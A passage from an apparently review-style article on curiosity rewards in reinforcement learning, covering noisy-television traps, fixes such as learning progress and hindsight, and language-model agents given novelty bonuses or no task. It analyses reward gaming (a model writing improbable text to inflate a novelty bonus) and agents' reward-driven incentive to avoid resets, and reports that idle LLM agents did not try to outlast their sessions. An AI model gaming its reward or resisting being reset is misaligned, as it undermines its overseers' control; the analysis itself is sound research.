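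Removing the firing action raised the ICM agent's score to 87 and the undirected agent's to 217. ICM covered about 38% as much ground as the undirected agent with the gadget and about 40% without it, so the firing was a symptom, and most of the shortfall had another cause.

Savinov and colleagues suspect from the videos that the agent stayed near walls with varied textures. Close to a wall, a small turn changes almost the whole picture, which leaves more room for prediction error than the same turn in the middle of a room. If so, the agent found a place where ordinary movement is hard to predict, even without a source of randomness. Simulated robot arms that learn from raw prediction error show a similar bias towards large, forceful movements.

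The results of firing may not be random either. Savinov and Lillicrap write that an agent should in theory be able to predict the result of tagging a wall, but that this seems to need a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. In that case, the result only looks like noise, and the agent can control it. ICM's features don't filter it out, because the network has to recognise the effects of firing to guess that the agent fired.

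The size of the gap may not be reliable, because Savinov and colleagues were comparing ICM with their own method, and they tuned every agent's settings on a level with a goal reward, then reused them in the levels without one. ICM might have explored better with settings chosen for those levels. But they averaged over 30 runs, far more than most studies in this field. They also used the set of actions from earlier work on these mazes, and state that they didn't search for one that would break ICM.

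### One step from the next room

The clearest example of an agent getting stuck in an ordinary game is in Burda and colleagues' random network distillation (RND) paper. OpenAI had expected curiosity to lead agents to new rooms and objects in Montezuma's Revenge, since the game is largely deterministic. Instead, an agent rewarded for forward-model error ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

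The randomness came from "sticky actions", a setting the researchers had added that makes the game repeat the agent's previous action at random, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of button presses. In *See, Hear, Explore* (2020), which rewards agents for unusual combinations of sound and picture, the chance of a repeat is 0.25 at each step.

Sticky actions make every step slightly unpredictable, but the effect is much larger at the edge of a room. Suppose the player has been walking towards the exit, stands one step from it, and now turns back. With probability 0.25 the game repeats the earlier step and the player crosses into the next room. Write $D$ for the distance, in feature space, between the screens that follow if the player crosses and if it doesn't. The best possible guess then leaves an expected error of

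$$0.25 \cdot 0.75 \cdot D^2 \approx 0.19\,D^2 .$$

In the middle of a room, a repeated step moves the player by only a few pixels, so $D$ is tiny. At the boundary, it changes the whole screen. If $D$ is 10 times as large there, the reward is 100 times as large, even though the chance of a repeat is the same everywhere.

An agent can cross between two screens repeatedly, because each crossing leaves it next to the boundary on the other side. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall, two other Atari games in which the player moves from screen to screen.

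All of these agents were trained on both the game's score and a curiosity reward. The RND agent and the forward-model agent differed only in what their predictors had to predict. The table gives the final average scores.

| Game | RND | Forward-model error | No curiosity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 |

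In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent scored less than a sixth as much as an agent with no curiosity reward, even though it could have earned more. But in the maze with the television, a goal reward was enough for some runs to recover. The forward-model agent also did nearly as well as RND in Venture, so random repeats don't trap an agent in every game. Burda and colleagues don't explain the difference.

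The large-scale study, published a couple of months earlier, may also have found no trap in its 48 Atari games because its agents seem to have played without sticky actions. *See, Hear, Explore* used similar environments for its main Atari tests, then added sticky actions in a separate experiment as a harder setting for curiosity based on prediction. Its own reward showed similar trends with and without them, but that reward was for associations between sound and picture, so the result doesn't show that a forward-model agent would cope.

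If this explanation is right, the good behaviour of the curiosity-only agents in 2018 depended on their worlds having very little randomness. A small amount of randomness, spread evenly through the game, was enough to trap an agent at the one kind of place where it made a large difference. Many real environments have places like that, such as a doorway or the edge of a table.

### A noisy room and a novelty bonus

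RND is less vulnerable to noise because it does not predict the next screen. When the player is at a room boundary, the screen is familiar whichever side the player ends up on. But RND can still reward an agent for noise that keeps producing unfamiliar screens. *Curiosity in Hindsight* notes that if the noise is diffuse enough, an agent may never learn the target function well and may get stuck.

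Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much time an RND agent spends in a room with random noise. Their maze has four rooms on an 11-by-11 floor, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. They added an extra coordinate to each position. It was always zero except in the bottom left room, where it took a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step. The agent couldn't influence the value, but it could choose whether to be in the room.

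The RND agent also earned a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as its novelty bonus. The researchers compared it with a goal-conditioned agent, which receives neither reward. That agent learns representations of states and heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's. As it visits states without finding the goal, their representations become less like the goal's, and the agent moves on.

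The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent did, and continued to do so after finding the goal. Over 300,000 steps it visited 91% of the cells in the enlarged state space, compared with 36% for the goal-conditioned agent. Without noise, the RND agent covered slightly less of the maze than the goal-conditioned agent, 82% compared with 90%.

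The high coverage does not show that the agents explored thoroughly. The extra random coordinate raised the number of cells from 121 to 371, which fits a noisy room of 25 floor cells each splitting into 11. About three quarters of all the cells were then in that room, and an agent could collect them by staying there while the coordinate changed. The room was by far the maze's largest source of unfamiliar states, which the bonus rewards.

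The noise had a small effect on the task. Without noise, the RND agent succeeded 90% of the time and the goal-conditioned agent 98%. With noise, these rates dropped by about 11% and 8%, respectively. The goal reward probably kept the RND agent from settling in the room, so a curiosity-only agent might have stayed longer. It might also have left eventually, because the random coordinate had a limited range that the predictor could have fully learned.

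The ratio of two to four doesn't isolate the effect of noise either. In the usual layout of this maze, an agent can reach the goal through either the top right or the bottom left room, so an agent that had settled on the bottom left route would spend more time in that room even without the noise. The comparison is also between two very different agents. It would be more direct to compare the RND agent's time in that room with and without the noise, but the team doesn't report this.

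A second experiment in the same maze suggests that the RND agent went after states it hadn't seen, whether chance or its own movements produced them. Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the random coordinate with one that the agent could move along freely in every room but that had no bearing on the goal. The RND agent explored about 65% of the resulting 1,331 cells, and the goal-conditioned agent explored about 40%.

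## Which behaviours change when the reward changes

Agents in Montezuma's Revenge whose curiosity reward was forward-model error got stuck crossing back and forth between two rooms, while RND agents did not. Getting stuck at noise therefore depends partly on the reward formula. The same may be true of avoiding resets, going near hazards and settling on dynamics that are hard to model. Researchers have proposed many replacement rewards, nearly all to stop agents from being attracted to noise. Their experiments measured that attraction with some care but hardly measured the other three behaviours.

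### Paying for improvement

Learning progress is the oldest of these cures. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write Schmidhuber's two rewards of 1991 side by side. Let $e_t(\theta)$ be the error that a model with weights $\theta$ makes on the agent's latest step, with $\theta_t$ the weights before the model trains on that step and $\theta_{t+1}$ the weights after. The two rewards are then

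$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1}).$$

The second is a one-step simplification of Schmidhuber's idea, which concerned the model's reliability in general.

A weakness of the simplification is that it scores the model on the observation the model has just trained on. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a coin toss, the coin lands heads (1), and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the result, to 0.55. The error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent receives a reward of 0.05 even though the model is no better at predicting the next toss. For a learner this simple, the reward is always a tenth of the error, so an agent would rank the coin against everything else just as it does under raw prediction error.

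Neural networks are less regular than that, so only an experiment can show how much the weakness matters. Bhaskara and Wang built a grid of 30 by 30 cells in which each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, which is learnable, each cell's picture is fixed, and neighbouring pictures are shifted copies of one another. In the right half, every visit produces a new random picture. The agent starts in the right half, next to the boundary, and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps with no task reward. They measured the distance between the world model's predictions and the true pictures in the left half, averaged over five seeds. A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of about 7.07.

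| Reward | Final error in the learnable half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus a learned baseline | 1.86 | 70.9% |
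| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error had almost stopped visiting the learnable half by step 15,000, and its model ended no better than the blank guess. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress did much better, but still worse on average than random movement. The researchers point out that random movement is hard to beat here because the grid has no walls and the learnable half is next to the start.

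The two RND rows differ only in the predictor's input, which partly determines whether RND resists noise. When the input is the agent's position, which never contains noise, RND works as a visit counter and the agent avoids the trap. If the predictor receives the picture instead, it keeps getting new pictures, and the agent falls into the trap almost as badly as it does with prediction error.

Time spent in the learnable half doesn't explain all the results in the table. The visit-count agent was there more often than the random mover but ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attributed its poor result to the time it kept spending on noisy cells, but the random mover spent more time on those. The order and spread of the visits probably mattered too, since the model trained on one step at a time.

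### A baseline for each place

The team's own reward, which comes second from last in the table, starts from a larger quantity. Imagine paying the agent after each update for the fall in error over everything it has ever seen, and adding up those payments over the whole run without discounting. For any one observation, the error after the first update cancels against the error before the second, and so on down the line. What remains is the error when the agent met the observation minus the error at the end of training:

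$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{\text{end}}).$$

The last term, the baseline, is unknown during training, so a small second network, the critic, estimates it by learning to predict the error that remains just after each update. Raw prediction error is the special case in which the baseline is zero, and one-step learning progress is the case in which it is a single noisy measurement.

The critic learns faster than the world model because it only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, not what the cell will show. In the random half, its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. If the critic sets the baseline too low for a noisy cell, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and each visit gives the critic another example to correct its estimate.

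This grid suits the method better than most environments would. When every pixel is 0 or 1 and the best guess is 0.5, the error is 7.07 whichever picture appears, so a good baseline cancels it exactly on every visit. Bhaskara and Wang also set negative rewards to zero, which is harmless when the error never varies. But suppose a lamp lights at random on one press in seven. The best guess is 1/7, the average error is about 0.245, and the error when the lamp lights is about 0.857. Subtracting the average and setting negative values to zero leaves an average reward of about 0.09 per press, which doesn't shrink with practice. If negative values were kept, the average would be zero. An agent with this reward might therefore still settle beside a source of rare, large surprises, though Bhaskara and Wang didn't test one.

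The experiment also leaves out planning and death. The agent keeps a running average of the reward in each cell and usually steps to the neighbouring cell with the highest average, without considering longer routes or later consequences.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which avoids scoring a model on what it has just learned. The forward model trains at intervals. A second network, $g$, learns to predict the size of the error that the previous version of the forward model would have made. On a new step the agent earns

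$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \log(\text{error of the present model on } o_{t+1}),$$

where $g$ also works in logarithms and the error is the mean squared difference from the real observation. If the earlier model would have had an error of 0.4 and the present one has 0.2, the reward is about 0.69. A television whose pictures produce the same average error before and after the update earns nothing on average.

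The paper proves that, if the noise is normally distributed and under some simplifying assumptions, this reward is at least proportional to information gain, and is zero only when the model has learned nothing. It calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem proves less than that, since a lower bound still allows a larger reward to go with a smaller gain.

In a curiosity-only test, agents explored a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit, over ten runs. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, choosing to stand idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The LPM agent visited more places than any other method in both versions, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, the best method was EDT, which rewards distance in time from states remembered in the current episode.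 It visited 1,276 places, compared with about 1,269 for LPM, a figure inferred from LPM's average over the three versions.

LPM covered more ground with a noisy wall than without one. Noise shouldn't help, so the difference of 165 places may be luck between runs. LPM's lead over the next best method averaged only 95 places, so that may be luck too. The safer conclusion is that noise did LPM no visible harm.

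A second test used a car in a valley, with three reward points at random places, so these agents were not driven only by curiosity. An extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached.

| Reward | Covered without noise | Covered with noise on demand |
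|---|---|---|
| ICM features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |

ICM's collapse is the clearest sign yet that its features don't filter out noise the agent controls. LPM lost the least, but its lead over the disagreement method is within the spread of results across five seeds. In the quiet version, four other methods covered more than LPM.

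We would expect this kind of reward to perform somewhat worse in an environment without noise. When an agent first enters unfamiliar territory, its model has not improved there yet, so there is no progress to reward. LPM could even give a negative reward then, if the error model $g$ has learned from familiar places to expect a small error and the actual error is large. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent was also rewarded for game points, the LPM reward did spike when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps, so the error model seems to catch up.

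### Explaining the noise afterwards

A third approach keeps prediction error but removes the part due to chance. *Curiosity in Hindsight*, by Jarrett and colleagues at DeepMind, illustrates this with a bet on a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the result, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number. That fully explains the loss, so the player has no reason to think that more bets would teach anything about the game.

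The agent's system does this with a note, $z$, written after each step by a network that has seen the outcome. The forward model then gets the note as an extra input and tries to rebuild the outcome. If that were all, the network could copy the whole outcome into the note and the error would vanish everywhere, including in places the agent has never understood. A second term therefore charges for any connection between the note and the situation it came from:

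$$r_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t,a_t,z)\rVert^2 + \log\frac{p(z\mid x_t,a_t)}{p(z)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and another network estimates the second. For a coin toss, the note can be "heads", which fully explains the outcome and which nobody could have predicted from the situation, so both terms fall to zero. For an unfamiliar corridor, a note that describes the wall depends on where the agent is standing, so the second term rewards the agent. The researchers prove that the reward disappears once the networks have learned everything they can, provided the networks can represent the world.

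"Curiosity in Hindsight" tests three agents in a small maze with no task reward: BYOL-Explore, which predicts its own learned summary of future observations, a hindsight version of BYOL-Explore, and an RND agent. Each agent saw only a 5-by-5 window around itself. Four moving blocks stood between the start and the far end, with a marker behind each. Without noise, all the agents reached all four markers. When the blocks moved at random, the original BYOL-Explore agent got little further than the second marker, while the other two explored the whole maze.

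The last version of the maze, where standing still filled the view with random pixels, is the cleanest noisy-television test on curiosity-only agents. The BYOL-Explore agent immediately began standing still and never stopped. RND also did badly. The hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise. Each result rests on three seeds, but that is enough to show a difference as large as the one between exploring the whole maze and never leaving the start area.

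The team compared agents with and without the game's points in Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions, the BYOL-Explore agent without points made no progress, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. So hindsight removed the attraction to noise without impairing ordinary exploration, whereas learning progress did not do both in the valley.

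In Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks and evading police, banks reappear in unpredictable places. The researchers therefore expect an agent rewarded for prediction error to keep entering and leaving the mazes and dropping bombs. The hindsight agent scored far higher, whether or not it was also rewarded for points. The team reported scores but not deaths, so it's unclear whether the agent also became more careful around the bombs.

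### Novelty counted in steps

Savinov and colleagues replaced prediction error with a reachability bonus, which depends on how many steps separate a view from those in the agent's memory. Changing the channel on a television always takes one step, so the new picture should count as close by, however strange it is.

Savinov and colleagues estimated the number of steps with a network trained on pairs of observations from the agent's own movements. Pairs a few steps apart were labelled "reachable", and pairs much further apart "not reachable". During an episode, the network compares the present view with up to 200 remembered ones. The agent adds the view to its memory only if the bonus is high enough. If it stored every view, the previous step would always be in memory and nothing would count as new.

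In the mazes with no task reward, the agent covered 475 grid cells, 6.6 times as many as ICM, although the paper's summary gives only "at least 4 times". The oracle agent covered 796. The agent did not fire at the walls as dramatically as the ICM agent did, which fits the reasoning about channels, because the view after a shot is one step from the view before it.

The result depends on a good reachability network. With a network trained on a different level, a single room with fixed wall textures, the agent covered only 43 cells, fewer than an agent with no reward. It covered 348 cells with a network trained on 30 levels at once. A curious agent of this kind can therefore fail in a new place because its distance estimates are wrong there.

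The reachability agent also resists noise less completely than the reasoning behind it suggests. In mazes where random images appeared in a corner of the view and agents also had a goal reward, its score fell from 26.2 to 18.7 (29%) when the images changed on their own, about the same percentage loss as the oracle agent's. When the images changed only on the agent's command, its score fell to 14.8 (44%), while the oracle lost no more than before. ICM lost about 68% in both cases. The reachability agent still seems somewhat attracted to noise it can trigger, probably because its network can't always tell that two unlike pictures are one step apart.

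The agent's memory starts empty in every episode, like the short-term memory in *Never Give Up*, so it has less reason to avoid a reset.

### Surprise and information in idealised agents

When an agent uses neural networks, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour comes from the reward or from poor learning. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) removes most of this difficulty by using small versions of idealised agents that keep exact beliefs about which world they are in. It compares two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent, both of which ignore task reward.

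An entropy-seeking agent wants observations that its beliefs make improbable. If $\xi(e)$ is the probability it gave to observation $e$, it earns $-\log \xi(e)$, which is surprisal again. (A variant earns $-\xi(e)$, which has an upper limit.) An information-seeking agent earns the fall in uncertainty about which world it is in:

$$r_t = H(w_{t-1}) - H(w_t),$$

where $w$ is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible worlds and $H$ is their entropy.

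In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", Aslanides placed a tile that gave out random symbols beside the starting point of a 10-by-10 maze. With 1,000 equally likely symbols, an entropy-seeking agent would get a reward of 6.9 per step for watching the tile. The entropy-seeking agents stayed there and did not explore. The information-seeking agent ignored the tile and explored the maze, because every world it considered possible contained the same noisy tile, so the symbols gave it no information about which world it was in. If it had needed to learn how the tile behaved, it would have had a reason to watch for a while, like the information-gain agents that kept returning to the ice beside lava.

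In the second experiment, a dispenser somewhere in the maze gave a reward three times in four. Nothing else was random, and there was no deliberate trap. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps, with one of two sets of beliefs. With the first set, the agent knew the layout and that there was exactly one dispenser. With the second, it was unsure about each tile separately.

| Agent | Maze explored, layout known | Maze explored, every tile uncertain |
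|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77% | 99% |
| Entropy-seeking, $-\xi(e)$ | 66% | 87% |
| Entropy-seeking, $-\log\xi(e)$ | 66% | 73% |

When the agents knew the maze's layout, the dispenser's location was all they had to learn. Once the information-seeking agent found it, there was nothing left to learn and all actions were worth the same, so it wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed on the dispenser, the only remaining source of randomness in the maze. When the information-seeking agent was instead uncertain about every tile, it had visited over 90% of the maze after 100 steps. Changing what an agent believed possible affected its behaviour about as much as changing its reward.

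The dispenser was also the only source of task reward, and the entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than an agent built to maximise it. Aslanides could not explain why that agent did so badly, and thought a fault in his planning code was possible but unlikely. Even so, an agent stuck on noise can look as if it is pursuing a goal when the noise and the goal are in the same place.

The two rewards should also lead to different responses to danger, because an ideal information-seeker avoids permanent traps, while an ideal entropy-seeker would accept one that was noisy enough. This follows from the formulas but is untested in these mazes, which contained no such trap.

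### Seeking calm instead

Glen Berseth and colleagues reversed the reward altogether in 2019 with SMiRL, short for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. Their agent fits a simple probability model to the states it has met so far in the episode and earns

$$r_t = \log p(s_t),$$

so familiar states pay best. They tried it in worlds that become disordered by themselves, such as Tetris, where pieces fall whatever the player does, and levels of the shooting game Doom in which enemies attack. Without a task reward, the agents learned to clear rows, avoid attacks and, in a simulated humanoid, keep from falling.

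A small calculation shows why the usual result reverses in such a world. Suppose that when the agent does nothing, each step brings a new arrangement of blocks, drawn from a thousand equally likely ones. A novelty bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ starts at its maximum of 1 without any effort, so the agent has little reason to do more than watch. The surprise-minimising agent gets about −6.9 a step for watching and about −2.3 if it learns to keep the blocks within ten tidy arrangements, so it has to acquire a skill to improve its reward.

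The roles reverse in an environment where little changes on its own. The novelty seeker has to travel to find anything new, while the surprise minimiser can stay at the start and collect nearly the highest possible reward. The empowerment agent that never left its corner of the lava grid also stayed put, but for a different reason. Neither novelty seeking nor surprise minimisation produces skills in every environment, and which one does depends on whether the environment changes without the agent acting.

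### Does fixing noise change how agents treat resets?

None of the experiments on learning progress, hindsight or reachability tested whether stopping agents from being drawn to noise changed how much they avoided resets. They measured places, rooms, prediction errors and points. The closest evidence is the offset in the reachability bonus and the ant that survived longer on a constant reward without moving much, but both concern the sign of the reward, not noise.

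The earlier worked example, in which the agent lost about 28.5 in reward by dying, suggests that removing the reward for noise could either weaken or strengthen its incentive to stay alive. If half of the frontier's reward of 0.5 a step came from noise, the fix cuts that reward to 0.25 and the loss from dying to about 12.7, which weakens the incentive. If instead the way back from the start contained noise that gave 0.25 a step, the fix raises the loss from 12.7 to 28.5.

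Rewards that subtract something can also fall below zero, as LPM's can. If the agent receives the end-of-episode signal, a run of negative rewards gives it a reason to end the episode, and SMiRL's reward is negative nearly all the time. Setting negative values to zero, as Bhaskara and Wang do, would remove that incentive and bring back the bias towards survival. This choice might affect resets more than the treatment of noise does, and a researcher could check by running one noise-robust agent with and without it in a game where the agent can die.

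The table lists each reward against the four tendencies. "Tested" means researchers observed the behaviour in agents with no task reward. "Tested with task reward" means they observed it in agents that also had a task reward. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the formula.

| Reward | Noise | Resets | Danger | Hard-to-model dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Stays with it (tested) | Avoids a dull start (behaviour tested, cause inferred) | Approaches (inferred) | Seeks until learned (tested) |
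| RND | Stays if it keeps producing unfamiliar input (tested) | Avoids a dull start (inferred) | Plays with hazards (tested with task reward) | Seeks only if the screens are new (inferred) |
| Learning progress | Mostly leaves it, though the one-step version did worse than random movement (tested) | Avoids while the frontier teaches more than the start (inferred) | Approaches until the outcome is learned (inferred) | Seeks while the model improves (inferred) |
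| Prediction error with hindsight | Ignores it (tested) | Avoids a dull start (inferred) | Approaches if the outcome is learnable (inferred) | Seeks the learnable part (inferred) |
| Reachability | Weaker pull (tested with task reward) | Depends on the offset, and the start is new each time (inferred) | Approaches if far from remembered places (inferred) | No strong pull to firing at walls (tested) |
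| Information gain | Ignores known noise, studies unknown noise (tested) | Depends on what is left to learn (inferred) | Slides into lava while studying ice (tested); ideal agents avoid permanent traps (proved) | Seeks while it is informative (inferred) |
| Entropy-seeking | Stops beside it (tested) | Accepts a reset that leads to noise (inferred) | Accepts a noisy trap (inferred) | Seeks whatever stays unpredictable (inferred) |
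| Surprise minimisation | Avoids or suppresses it (inferred) | May seek the end if the signal is on (inferred) | Avoids disruptive threats (tested) | Avoids (inferred) |

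## Language-model agents with novelty bonuses or no task

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Many current agents are language models connected to tools such as a command line. None of the agents in this section is driven only by curiosity. They start with everything their model learned from text, and researchers who give them a novelty bonus add it to a task reward. Some agents run without a task, but they have no novelty bonus and are not trained while they run. Two systems do learn without a task reward, but neither uses a language model to seek out surprising observations.

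Experiments with these agents therefore can't confirm that curiosity alone produces a behaviour. They can show whether similar rewards create similar incentives in a very different kind of system, and what an agent does with neither a task nor a reward for novelty.

### What counts as surprising for a text generator

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how reinforcement learning applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added, so a forward model given the state and the action could predict it perfectly. The only randomness is in the language model's choice of token. Researchers therefore have to decide what else should count as new.

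Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They converted each answer to a maths problem into a short code and counted how often each code occurred, but most answers fell into the same code or neighbouring ones. They then paid the model for answers that it considered improbable itself. For an answer of $T$ tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$ to a question $q$, the bonus is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q),$$

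where $\pi$ is the model's own probability for each token. This is surprisal again, but it measures how badly the model predicts its own text, not its environment.

The expected value of this bonus is the average entropy of the model's choices, so a model with no other reward would do best by picking every token uniformly at random. If it gave each token it chose a probability of about 0.8, it would earn 0.22 per token. Choosing evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would earn it 10.8. Practice would not reduce that reward, because random text stays improbable however much of it the model writes. This is the version of the noisy-television problem in which the agent has a remote control, since the model can always generate its own noise.

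Yang and colleagues point out that a model can inflate this kind of novelty score by writing incoherent text, and Dai and colleagues warn that unconstrained exploration could encourage improbable, low-quality answers. Both describe an incentive rather than an observed collapse into gibberish.

### Capping the bonus

Dai and colleagues' safeguard limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward. If $r$ is the reward for a right or wrong answer, the model receives

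$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right),$$

where $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the cap, and the weight $\omega$ typically shrinks during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, $\omega$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 4. The bonus can then raise a wrong answer to −0.75 at most, so gibberish never beats a correct answer.

The cap does less when no answer is correct. GRPO, one of the training algorithms the team used, has the model write several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, three of them earn a bonus of 0.05, and the least probable earns 0.25. The least probable answer then scores 1.73 and the others −0.58. Without any bonus, a group with one correct answer and three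 wrong ones would produce the same scores. On a problem that the model can't solve, training would therefore push it towards its least probable wrong answer as strongly as towards a correct one. Shrinking $\omega$ hardly helps, because the division scales the remaining differences back up.

This calculation follows from the formulas and assumes the bonus is applied before the division. Dai and colleagues regard part of the effect as a benefit because it corrects overconfidence. They prove that, among wrong answers, the ones the model was most confident in lose the most probability. GRPO also penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. In the team's tests, the complete method, which also includes a bonus for uncertainty about future reward, raised scores by about three points on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. This suggests gaming did not dominate the training.

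### Paying only for correct answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, pay for novelty only when the answer is correct. A separate small model turns each answer into a list of numbers $z$ that represents its meaning, and a memory $\Phi$ holds the numbers for other answers to the same problem. The bonus is

$$r_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\big(1-\max_{z'\in\Phi}\cos(z,z')\big),$$

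where the cosine is close to 1 for answers with nearly the same meaning. A correct answer that resembles an earlier one earns almost nothing, much as a familiar room earns little from a visit count.

The team adds this bonus after GRPO has rescaled the task rewards. In the group of four wrong answers above, every answer then scores zero, so the model has no incentive to fail in an unusual way. If all four answers are correct, the task reward again gives no signal, but the bonus favours the solution least like the others.

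The gate checks only whether the answer is correct, so a model might still earn a novelty bonus by putting a familiar solution in unusual words. The method depends on the small model to distinguish a new strategy from a paraphrase. Dai and colleagues' failed attempt at counting gives reason to doubt that it can, since their representation of answers barely distinguished one from another.

Across six sets of maths problems, the full method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy from 47.1% with plain GRPO to 52.0%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. The full method combines a novelty bonus with restarting hard problems from a promising partial answer. The bonus alone raised the two measures by 4.0 and 4.2 points. On a second small model, the full method raised them by only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

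Researchers disagree about when to reward novelty. Hu and colleagues give no novelty bonus for wrong answers, but i-MENTOR, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, applies its bonus selectively to them. An unusual wrong answer may be a step towards a solution the model has never found, or it may be noise, and the bonus doesn't distinguish between the two. Yang and colleagues also note that nobody has compared these methods on a shared benchmark.

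### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

An agent with no task and no bonus shows what the pretrained model does by default. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop that fed each response back as the start of the next cycle. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agents could store and search notes that lasted across cycles, and message a human operator, who replied only when an agent wrote first. They had no other way to act on the world.

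The system prompt told them: "You have no external task and can do what you want." Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Building projects | Studying itself | Philosophical writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent began with how ants find routes by following scent trails. It invented a variant in which ants also leave warning scents, wrote a program to simulate it, and checked the program for errors by reasoning through it, because it couldn't run code. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle, then revised the experiment to predict only the type of action. One Claude Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a thing remains the same when all its parts are replaced,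 to theories of consciousness and the idea that its conversation with the operator would end.

Many of these agents stayed with one theme and built on it, more like a person working on a project than like the curious agents in games, which seek out unfamiliar screens. Szeider mildly encouraged variety with a message that appeared when an agent's reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next, but runs of this length rarely triggered it.

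The patterns depend partly on the set-up. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and explained that it existed in cycles, which invites an agent to write about its own existence. The operator's replies also steered some runs. For example, the Opus agent turned to endings after the operator mentioned being mortal. Szeider kept the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, between 0 and 0.2, so repeated runs of one model were likely to resemble each other. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and does not claim that the agents are conscious or self-aware.

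No agent tried to continue beyond its session or asked for more capabilities. This is weak evidence about whether such agents would avoid resets. A curiosity-only agent in Mario avoids dying because it would lose reward. These agents had no reward to lose, their notes survived from cycle to cycle, and they had no tool that could have kept them running. The setup also contained no danger for them to approach.

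### Agents that set their own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can run code. The agent could read, write and list files in the folder that held its own program. In each run it proposed a task, solved it and stored a summary in a file that later runs could read. Its prompt encouraged it to be curious, but it received no reward for curiosity.

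The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs to find perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in such models' training text. It explored its folder only when the prompt told it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. If it failed to record a finished task, it proposed the same task again in the next run.

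This is nearly the opposite of novelty-seeking. An RND agent would get less and less reward for the same file, because its predictor trains on every visit. Nachkov and colleagues' agent had no such mechanism and its weights never changed, so only its notes could keep it from repeating itself. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers had it store each task together with the action and the outcome. When they asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it. The study reports only qualitative observations of one small model, and larger models may choose better.

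### Solutions that agents see and ignore

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents with an ordinary task respond to a useful surprise. In three standard benchmarks, they planted the complete solution to the task in the agent's environment. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), the solution was a file in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle simulated email, notes and payments, it was a command described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

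The table gives the range across three models, as a share of attempts.

| Tasks | Agent saw the solution | Agent used it |
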